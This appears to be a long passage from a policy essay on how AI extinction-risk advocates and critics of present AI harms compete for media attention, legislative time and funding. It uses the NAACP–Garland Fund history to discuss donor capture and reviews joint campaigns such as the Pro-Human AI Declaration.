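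The same researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. In the United States, right-wing outlets wrote more about AI causing extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote more about weak safeguards on chatbots. Right-wing outlets also reported on discrimination and toxic content more often than left-wing ones (36% of articles, against 25%). Much of that right-wing coverage consisted of complaints about bias against conservatives, so it hardly helps the critics' cause.

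Measuring each topic's share of coverage at a single time can't show whether one topic displaced another. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage over time and found that it became more focused on danger after ChatGPT's release. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common. These could harm the critics in a way that counting topics would miss, because a reader who sees only "AI risks" may think of a robot uprising rather than a rejected mortgage application.

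Favourable coverage of AI may displace more reporting on present harms than extinction warnings do. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) found that about 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI, but only about 0.05% mentioned both AI and climate change. His search would have missed articles that discussed a data centre's electricity bill without using the words "climate change". If only about one AI story in 200 mentions the climate, extinction is too small a topic to explain most of the neglect.

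Safety advocates have had the opposite complaint. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, CNN (2023) observed that the news media were conveying the experts' alarm with far less urgency than the experts themselves.

Extinction stories did not dominate coverage up to late 2024, and there is no good evidence that they reduced reporting on present harms. The two large counts of coverage end nearly two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines, so they can't show what happened in September 2026.

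### Lawmakers' time

American state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The growth coincided with the rise of extinction warnings, but few of the best-known categories of bill concern extinction. By March 2026, Free State Foundation (2026) had counted 188 bills on deepfakes in 38 states for that year's sessions. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reported close to 100 bills on chatbots, of which at least a dozen became law. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, said chatbot bills far outnumbered those in every other category. Free State Foundation's count of deepfake bills was higher, so the two organisations must categorise bills differently.

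Those disagreements make it hard to give an exact share for catastrophic risk. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, listed bills on the most advanced models as one of several categories, including health care, employment and pricing algorithms. But counting bills can be misleading, because California's SB 1047 alone occupied lobbyists, executives and the governor for months, while many deepfake bills attract little notice.

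For MIT's *AI Governance Map*, researchers used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents, mostly American federal proposals, by the risks they cover. Security flaws, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency were among the best-covered risks, while environmental harm and the centralisation of power were among the least covered. This supports the critics' feeling that lawmakers neglect their concerns, but loss of control was not among the five best-covered risks either. The researchers interpret the pattern as a preference for making models safe over protecting people, but also warn that lawmakers may not have reached the newer subjects yet.

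Hearings are a better test than bills, because a committee has a limited number of days and witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified over 15 hours. Leach, who shares many of the critics' views, concluded that senators had sidelined present harms. But she attributes this to the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told senators that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". If extinction warnings had dominated the hearings, he would presumably have taken a pause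 more seriously.

Congress has since moved further from the safety advocates' agenda. After a hearing in April 2025, R Street Institute judged that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top congressional concern. In March 2026, a Senate panel held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described it as a deliberate turn away from doomsday scenarios. Federal officials have also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, and Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that this pressure may have reduced the number of states that passed AI laws in 2026. Those officials threaten state laws against biased hiring software more than PauseAI does.

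Lawmakers can also discuss both kinds of harm at the same meeting. At a House roundtable in April 2026, fears of destruction came up alongside pornographic deepfakes and federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). A union that wants a Senate hearing on superintelligence to cover both could make its support conditional on a witness who will discuss workplace surveillance.

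The critics' best example is the international summit that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites it as a sign of existential risk's growing place in policy. Three of the four sessions on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth with AI's effects on society. The organisers said other institutions were already handling bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those institutions get comparable money and attention, but a summit attended by heads of government is hard to match. Extinction warnings therefore pushed present harms down the agenda in at least one important place, though there is little evidence that they did so in American legislatures.

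### The British institute's change of name

Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Its early programme covered AI's effects on society as well as weapons and loss of control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

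This was a clear case of displacement, because a public body explicitly gave up work on a present harm. But the government replaced it with work on fraud and images of child abuse, which are also present harms, since criminals already use AI for both.

The circumstances suggest that security and diplomacy mattered more than fear of extinction. Kyle announced the change around the Munich Security Conference and linked it to economic growth. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Ruling out work on "freedom of speech" also addressed a complaint from American conservatives rather than safety advocates. That June, the Trump administration also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

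Existential-risk advocates bear some responsibility for the institute dropping its work on bias. Ian Hogarth, who led the task force from which the institute grew, had warned in 2023 of a race to "God-like AI", and people with similar worries helped shape the institute's early work. They made catastrophic risk its main focus, which probably made bias easier to drop. Research on loss of control also continued after the change. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered without the government's internal papers, but the public record suggests that national-security priorities were the main cause.

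### Research and grant money

Bristow and colleagues report that the critics believe concern about existential risk diverts funding as well as attention, and that some safety advocates deny the critics are worse funded. Even if the critics do have less funding, that would not show that the money was diverted from them. An effective altruist donor who had never heard of superintelligence might have given to malaria nets or animal welfare rather than to Timnit Gebru's institute.

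The charge is more plausible against companies and governments, which might otherwise have spent the money on present harms. The 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from existing products. But the decisions may have been unrelated, since technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. In 2024 OpenAI also disbanded the team it had created to work on controlling superintelligence, so work on extinction risk was not protected from cuts either.

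At least one charitable foundation's giving does not fit the charge. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave another $1.1 million over two years, raising the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. One grant is weak evidence about the whole field, and the foundation may have begun considering it before the statement appeared.

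Researchers' careers are harder to divide than money. A graduate student who spends five years on controlling superintelligence can't spend them on facial recognition. Critics complain that safety organisations recruit more effectively on campuses. However, about half the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used vocabulary from both fields, so the choice may be less permanent than it seems.

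There is no good evidence on whether work on existential risk has taken research or grant money from work on present harms. The most useful evidence would be funders' records from before and after 2023, including the applications they rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. Company budgets would also help, particularly if they showed managers moving jobs between the two kinds of work.

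## What money from AI safety funders does to the groups that take it

Safety donors could change the work on present harms just by funding it. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis called this kind of influence "movement capture", the process by which private funders use their money to influence what civil rights organisations decide to do. It can happen without anyone giving orders or acting in bad faith. In Francis's example, the funders were radicals whose grant led to one of the most admired court rulings in American history.

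### How much money there is

Safety donors have far more to give than they did when the two camps first quarrelled. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research. Little of the spending described in the paper would reach groups that fight data centres.

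The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, on which grants to make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that its advisers recommended $34.3 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the share for AI at about $29 million. The Future of Life Institute has less need for other donors because Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens in 2021 that were then worth about $665 million.

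Foundations that care more about present harms have begun to pool their money. In October 2025 ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

Academic critics of AI have much less money. *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024), written for a centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists American grants for critical AI research. The amounts it gives add up to roughly $7.4 million over several years. The largest is $2.72 million, which the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, awarded to five research centres in 2024. The list mostly covers humanities scholarship and gives no figures for DAIR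 or the AI Now Institute, so it doesn't show what the whole critical movement receives. The gap in funding is also larger than the gap in the number of people funded, because Coefficient Giving pays for computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies.

Some safety money already goes to subjects close to the critics' own. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, but not for new AI tools. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a Fairness Track, whose three advisers in 2025 included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, the advocates of "critical bridging".

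The Fairness advisers recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than the fund had expected. The fund had expected the same amount from the Freedom Track, whose advisers recommended nearly $14 million. Advisers on each track could support applications from other tracks, so these totals don't show how much work on fairness the fund paid for. But the Fairness advisers' largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an established AI safety institute. The published list includes no union or tenants' group, though perhaps none applied.

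### Influence without orders

A donor can change a movement just by choosing which groups to fund. Suppose a movement has ten groups with two paid staff each. Six want to stop data centres, and four want companies to audit their software. If a donor who likes audits pays for ten more staff at each of the four, the share of the movement's staff who work against data centres falls from 60% to 20%, although no group has changed its position.

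Real funders have preferences of this kind. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes mainstream philanthropic institutions as favouring gradual change, expertise and the persuasion of elites over mass engagement. Leonard found a similar bias in the AI institutes supported by the National Science Foundation, which study how people can use AI for good but not whether they should. One studies how officials can foster trust in AI, which, as Leonard points out, seems to rule out the possibility that people would be better off distrusting it.

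Groups that apply for funding learn which proposals succeed. Leonard noticed that critical AI projects tend to have broad, ambitious mission statements that appeal to funders, and often publish little about what they did afterwards. A group that opposes workplace surveillance might likewise present a project as research on "human oversight of AI" because a safety donor is more likely to fund that. At first, only the description may change. But the group then has to deliver what it promised, so it hires someone who knows about oversight, and that person will have ideas about what the group should do next.

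A group that grows on a funder's money finds it harder to give that money up. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees it believes in to propose bigger budgets. Its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. That is more than double its support over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. This may suit a research organisation, but a campaign group that tripled its staff on one grant would have to dismiss two-thirds of them if the donor left. Its director might avoid making demands that the donor dislikes, even if the donor never mentioned them.

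Donors also gain legitimacy. A safety funder accused of ignoring racism can point to its grant to a civil-rights group, and that group may be reluctant to join the criticism.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Francis traced this kind of influence through the archives of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its biggest funder. In 1916 the NAACP began a national campaign against lynching and mob violence. It persuaded the House of Representatives to pass an anti-lynching bill, which failed in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not a fair trial.

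The money came from Charles Garland, who refused a million-dollar inheritance because he objected to capitalism, until Roger Baldwin, a civil-liberties campaigner, suggested putting it into a fund for radical causes. Garland told the directors not to control grantees through conditions. The fund's first two grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the fund's only Black director, advised the fund to keep supporting that work and to finance more cases like *Moore*. He put school funding last among his five recommendations.

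In May 1929 the directors abandoned Garland's approach. They stopped accepting applications and decided to choose their own projects through committees. One committee, made up of Johnson and two white directors, proposed spending about $300,000 on equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

After other directors objected, the committee prepared a plan for $100,000. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a draft, but White stalled. White eventually wrote that if Ernst would tell him specifically what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." When he sent the draft, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship". The board approved the plan by six votes to five in 1930. It covered schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, but included no programme against lynching.

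The Depression then destroyed much of the fund's wealth. Its directors cut the four subjects to two and the immediate budget to $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, decided this was enough for only one subject and chose education. His campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Francis also categorised the subjects in the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, when education began taking up much more of the board's time.

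John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, gave almost the opposite account in a debate with Francis. According to Dan Ernst's summary, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt thought the NAACP's leaders had subtly directed the fund's money to an agenda they already had. Witt has since found the question of who captured whom less interesting. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he calls the result "mutual remaking", because Black organisations learned about organising from the fund's union leaders, who in turn learned how badly white unions' racism was holding them back. Communists and their sympathisers on the board opposed the NAACP grant and lost by a single vote, he adds, so the board hardly had one agenda to impose.

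White's letters are good evidence that he was writing what Ernst wanted in the spring of 1930, but weaker evidence that the fund caused the whole shift to education. The plan still covered four subjects, and the Depression and Houston's decision later reduced them to one. Lynching had also become less common, so the NAACP might have moved towards other subjects anyway. The Tuskegee Institute recorded 76 Black victims in 1919 and 7 in 1929, although the number rose to 20 in 1930.

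Francis considers the objection that the NAACP made a strategic choice to survive. She replies that this ignores how little power its Black leaders had to refuse white donors. No foundation or large donor had supported the NAACP before the Garland Fund did. She concedes that the campaign against lynching continued, but says it shrank to lobbying Congress. Although *Brown* transformed constitutional law, a good result doesn't disprove capture, which is about who makes the decisions.

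The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Is Once Again Undermining Racial Justice Movements* argues that the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez accepted a foundation-approved version of organising that ruled out economic pressure on big agriculture.

Coefficient Giving's recent changes partly resemble the Garland Fund's in 1929, because it now considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, whereas eleven Garland Fund directors voted on the NAACP's money. But Coefficient Giving still funds other people's proposals, and the organisations it describes are mostly research groups with aims close to its own. The resemblance would become worrying if Coefficient Giving began to design campaigns for unions or tenants.

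### How donors built the AI safety field

The NAACP had an agenda before its main donor arrived. AI safety, by contrast, grew up with its donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a few organisations with close ties to transhumanism and a small group of private donors. Those donors also connected it to the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, his own institute's main donor, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Campos and Schiff think the field's shared culture partly explains why critics call it a "near-monoculture". (Campos founded SaferAI, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 in 2025, so he knows the field from the inside.)

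In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces ideas. They examined its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruitment and research reinforce each other. To illustrate this, they imagine a computer science student who wants to do some good. Without anyone needing to tell them what to think, the student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

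Ahmed and her colleagues chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily through his FTX Future Fund. His company went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, but the community kept growing. Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to take a term off from teaching, thinking of it as an ordinary grant and not looking into the ideas behind it. She and some colleagues had also seen people on the forums advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism.

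Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society said in the same interview that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, which place people with policy expertise in lawmakers' offices. He asked how many other views might be available if donors had not directed so much money to one.

This is good evidence that money and careers helped to spread a particular set of ideas. But every successful academic field recruits students and rewards work on its favoured problems. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in the same depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is the more closed of the two fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who worked outside universities escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. A union has a more practical reason to pay attention,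 because any policy adviser it hires through a safety fellowship will probably arrive with firm views about which problems matter most.

### Journalists, video-makers and political groups

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for it in 2025, of which $200,000 depended on matching gifts. The money was for general support, so Tarbell could decide how to spend it.

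A donor could affect the news without ever seeing an article, because a newsroom with a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes and Coefficient Giving funds, has shown signs of independence by printing sharp criticism of safety advocates' insularity and ties to AI companies. But donors may find that criticism easier to tolerate than an argument that extinction risk is nonsense, so a harder test of independence is whether Tarbell would pay a reporter who believed that.

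The Future of Life Institute pays more directly for its message. In 2025 it launched the Digital Media Accelerator, which funds people who make videos and other online material about AI's dangers. It advertises the programme openly, whereas nobody has admitted paying for most of the influencers' posts that promoted sales of Nvidia's chips to China. But viewers may never visit the institute's website, so the creator needs to name the donor in the video itself. American rules on paid endorsements, which mainly concern products, may not require this.

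Donors to political groups can be harder to identify. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead the pro-safety group Public First Action. American law allows this type of nonprofit to keep its donors secret. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given the group $20 million, but the public can't check who else has contributed.

Public First Action can keep its donors secret, so a union that plans to campaign beside it could reasonably ask whether other AI companies or their shareholders are funding it. Secrecy is sometimes justified. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its members' names, because those members faced reprisals. A wealthy AI investor faces much less danger. Build American AI, on the industry's side, can also keep its donors secret.

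Political opponents have accused safety groups of astroturfing, which means passing off a donor's campaign as a popular movement. One dispute concerns the origins of Humans First, Alexander McCoy's former group. Partisans have an interest in making this accusation, and a safety donor's involvement would not prove it. Better evidence would be records of who paid the first salaries, who chose the leaders, and whether members can replace them. Coefficient Giving's policy of starting organisations is a reason to check for astroturfing, but it is not evidence against any particular group. An organisation's origins also don't determine what it becomes. The NAACP, for example, began in 1909 with mostly white leaders and grew into a mass organisation under Black leaders.

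### The case for taking the money

A group that refuses money from AI safety funders such as Coefficient Giving can still be captured, because it has to find other donors and they have priorities too. Francis cites a 1969 study by Robert Allen, who argued that the Ford Foundation used grants to "tame" the Congress of Racial Equality and move it from Black power towards Black capitalism. Ford now helps fund both DAIR and AI Now. Leonard also lists a Google donation that paid for humanities courses on responsible AI, and the teachers' union AFT has accepted support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

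Public money is no safer, as the Trump administration showed in April 2025 when it cancelled more than a thousand existing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. HistPhil notes that foundations can't replace what the government has cut from science, education and social services. Metcalf told Hendrix that many civil-society organisations already do good work on AI but lack the safety advocates' money and coherence. If a tenants' group closes because it can't pay a salary, software will still set its members' rents, and the landlords' lobbyists will have one less opponent.

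Some people in AI safety want donors to fund groups that disagree with them, partly because a field that funds only its allies may not hear about its mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track is a modest step in that direction, and the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* keeps it for another year.

The Garland Fund went further and, as Witt describes, supported both the NAACP and the Communist-led International Labor Defense while the two were at odds over the defence of the Scottsboro Nine, Black teenagers whom Alabama had accused of rape. It also funded a Communist newspaper and a social-democratic organisation.

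Safety donors may find this harder because they think they have little time. Coefficient Giving believes that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and expects to reject even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its top priorities. A funder in that position has little reason to support people who call superintelligence a fantasy, and more reason to support a union that doubts the danger but wants the same inspection law that the funder wants.

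Taking the money can still damage a critic's credibility. Ahmed told Hendrix that a philosopher once asked her whether people in AI safety disclose their funding, as researchers with tobacco money have to. DAIR could lose much of its authority as an independent critic if it took a grant from a safety donor. A food bank that needs help with faulty benefits software would risk less by taking one.

### Which terms help

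Recipients can ask for better terms, but each of the usual ones deals with only part of the problem.

| Condition | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | A donor's choosing the recipient's projects | Fear that the donor won't renew |
| Public disclosure | Hidden interests | Influence that is in plain sight |
| Several funders | Collapse when one donor leaves | Pressure from donors who think alike |
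| No donor veto over demands | Direct control of strategy | Self-censorship by staff |

According to Francis, W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, preferred grants that Black organisations could spend independently and distrusted those that required "cooperation" with a white board. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives general support, the kind of grant Du Bois preferred.

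But the directors dropped Garland's instruction not to control recipients after only seven years. A recipient should therefore get the promise in a multi-year contract, and try to save enough to survive for about six months without the donor. That would give its director time to look for other money before dismissing anyone.

Having several funders helps only if they are independent. A group with a $500,000 budget loses 60% of it if a donor giving $300,000 leaves. If five donors give $60,000 each instead, losing one cuts the budget by 12%. But the five may all leave together if they take advice from the same people.

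A recipient should also find out where its funder's money comes from. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. It said that more than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so most of the money still came from one couple.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to broaden its grantees' support with matching pledges. If it promises to match gifts dollar for dollar up to $100,000, a grantee has to raise $100,000 elsewhere to receive the full amount. This rewards independence, but it favours organisations that already know other rich donors, and a tenants' group without such contacts might never collect the pledged money.

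A ban on donor vetoes has to cover committees as well as contracts. The Garland Fund gave itself three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the NAACP's grant, so it could outvote the NAACP without a formal veto. A union could bar donors from any body that chooses its demands. It could also publish the size and terms of each grant, so that members who elect their leaders could ask why, for example, the union had stopped criticising data centres.

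None of these conditions affects which groups get money. A recipient can keep its full independence while the donor leaves more radical groups to run out of money. To prevent that, recipients would have to bargain together. They could ask the donor to pay into a common fund and let all the groups in the coalition, including those the donor would not have chosen, vote on how to divide the money.

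## What joint campaigns have achieved and where they broke down

The two camps have campaigned together often enough that outsiders can compare what each wanted with what it got. The critics' closest thing to a common programme is the People's AI Action Plan, which more than 90 organisations launched in July 2025, days before Trump announced his own AI plan. The organisations included DAIR, Data & Society, the Service Employees International Union and Brian Merchant's newsletter. The launch statement, published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, mostly lists broad aims such as good jobs and clean energy. The members were to work out the "concrete pathways" themselves. One member, the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, did so in *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*. The institute wants the government to break up concentrations of power in the AI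 industry and make dominant firms give others fair access to computing power.

The main joint text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles that the Future of Life Institute published in March. Sanders also proposed two bills, one on data centres in March and one on superintelligence in September. He described the second in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

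| Demand | People's plan (launch statement) | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Sanders's bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | General calls for accountability | Legal liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives | Up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban (September) |
| Preemption | Against it | No explicit position | Not a main term |
| Data-centre limits | Clean, affordable energy, but no specific limit | None | No new centres until Congress passes AI laws (March) |
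| Pre-release testing | Objections to untested systems, but no specific test | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health; review of highly autonomous systems before development | Federal review of advanced models (September) |
| Ban on superintelligence | None | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Permanent (September) |
| Surveillance | Against abuses in policing and immigration; affected communities may reject a system | Rights over personal data; no exploiting of data on users' emotions | Not a main term |
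| Labour protections | Good jobs; workers' control over how AI is introduced | Shared prosperity; democratic consent to changes in work | Laws to share AI's economic gains (March) |

The People's plan doesn't contradict the joint declaration. The main difference is that the critics' plan leaves out superintelligence, while the declaration leaves out data centres. About ten organisations signed both, including the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the consumer group Public Citizen and the watchdog Tech Oversight Project.

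The other 80 or so are not on the declaration's list of organisations. DAIR, Data & Society, the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League are all absent. Their absence does not prove that they refused, since some may never have considered signing. No group that works mainly on extinction risk is on the list for the People's plan. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, did sign the declaration as an individual. In 2023 she had said that the corporations controlling AI were a bigger risk than conscious machines.

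### The New Orleans declaration

In January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. According to Nguyen, participants said that Max Tegmark had invited them, and union representatives sat beside church leaders and conservative academics. The Future of Life Institute had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said she had often seen companies dominate such events because of their size and money. The institute had invited people from the industry in 2017, when it drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed those principles and later competed with each other to build AI.

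According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), written for the institute, those at the New Orleans meeting ratified the new declaration after several workshops to draft it. Even its least popular position won approval from 94% of those present. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly people agreed that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots.

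The safety advocates gave up very little. In October 2025 the institute had published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably. Only seven of the declaration's 33 principles come under the heading of keeping humans in charge, but one of them repeats this demand, the institute's main one, in nearly the same words.

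The partners got principles on children, liability, monopolies and privacy into the declaration. Parents' groups did best, since the principles on chatbots are among the most specific. Unions got less, with no right to bargain over AI at work and no limit on software that monitors employees. The declaration also never mentions discrimination, the starting point for Buolamwini's research and Robert Williams's complaint. The meeting was confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed a clause on discrimination. But a text that needs near-unanimous support from both progressives and Bannon's allies is unlikely to include much about race, policing or immigration.

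The religious conservatives contributed an opposition to transhumanism that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres might recognise. The declaration's preamble condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project". Gebru and Torres object to transhumanism partly because of its roots in eugenics, whereas Toscano wants to protect the family. If the TESCREAL thesis were true of all safety advocates, all three would find the declaration's sponsors strange allies.

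In a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. The institute commissioned the poll to test its own principles, and respondents could agree with a principle without giving anything up. People can also want a ban while ranking extinction last among their worries about AI.

The campaign has since formed a more formal organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 members and plans to coordinate policy, design alternative AI systems and develop campaign messages. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, the investor and grant-maker Omidyar, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. Weingarten helped to draft the declaration because Tegmark consulted her, but no union or tenants' group has a seat on the committee that now sets the coalition's direction.

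### The September assembly and the cost of working with the right

Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders told them, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted Trump to act without Congress and to cut China off from American chips.

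Those two demands are hard to combine. Trump could offer China access to chips in treaty talks, but not if he has promised to cut it off completely. The assembly didn't have to resolve this conflict, because nobody there was negotiating a bill.

Most of the other speakers had narrower concerns. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, listed a Catholic archbishop, an evangelical leader, Hollywood actors and politicians from both parties. Weingarten wanted candidates to promise to make safety as important as innovation. She cited as a model an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. She said parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

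Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. This was a gain for the safety advocates, though she may have been reacting to the same break-ins and resignations as everyone else.

The drawbacks of working with Bannon's side are easier to see in Humans First, the cross-party group where Alexander McCoy ran the left coalition and Amy Kremer, the January 6 rally organiser, ran the conservative coalitions. In March 2026 the group held a town hall in a Manhattan church, where three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke to a mostly liberal audience of about 50. Spitfire News reported that Allen, who had voted for Trump and helped to start the group, sat at the back.

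Kremer had recently led members to the office of the speaker of Florida's House of Representatives to demand a vote on the state's AI Bill of Rights. The bill would require a parent's consent for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. To enforce it, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, perhaps by collecting identity documents. In Manhattan, nearly everyone raised a hand when an organiser asked who was worried about mass surveillance, but the organisers were also asking them to support a bill that could increase it.

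Nathalie Maréchal used age verification to illustrate why progressives should ask who will enforce a law. The Florida bill is a real example, because a left-wing member of Humans First who shared her view would be lending credibility to a measure that Maréchal thinks the present government would abuse. Spitfire News made a similar point about the Kids Online Safety Act, whose Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, has suggested she wants to restrict what children can read online about transgender people.

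On the other hand, the critics could not have won their biggest victory in Congress without Republicans, and Blackburn led that vote.

### Two groups on one march

The protest that PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug held in London in February 2026 required much less compromise, because neither group had to adopt the other's demand. Pull the Plug wanted the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, while PauseAI wanted governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

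The demand for citizens' assemblies still caused disagreement among safety advocates. One feared that binding assemblies would be a disaster, because much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that an assembly is different from an opinion poll. Its members are usually a small group who are paid to hear expert witnesses and study the subject before they vote.

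This was a disagreement about who should make decisions about AI, which is also the subject of the critics' main complaint about safety organisations. An assembly might ban superintelligence, or it might decide that data centres were a more urgent problem. That uncertainty gives people who want to slow AI whatever the public thinks a reason to be nervous, but those who mainly object to unelected executives deciding for everybody should welcome an assembly.

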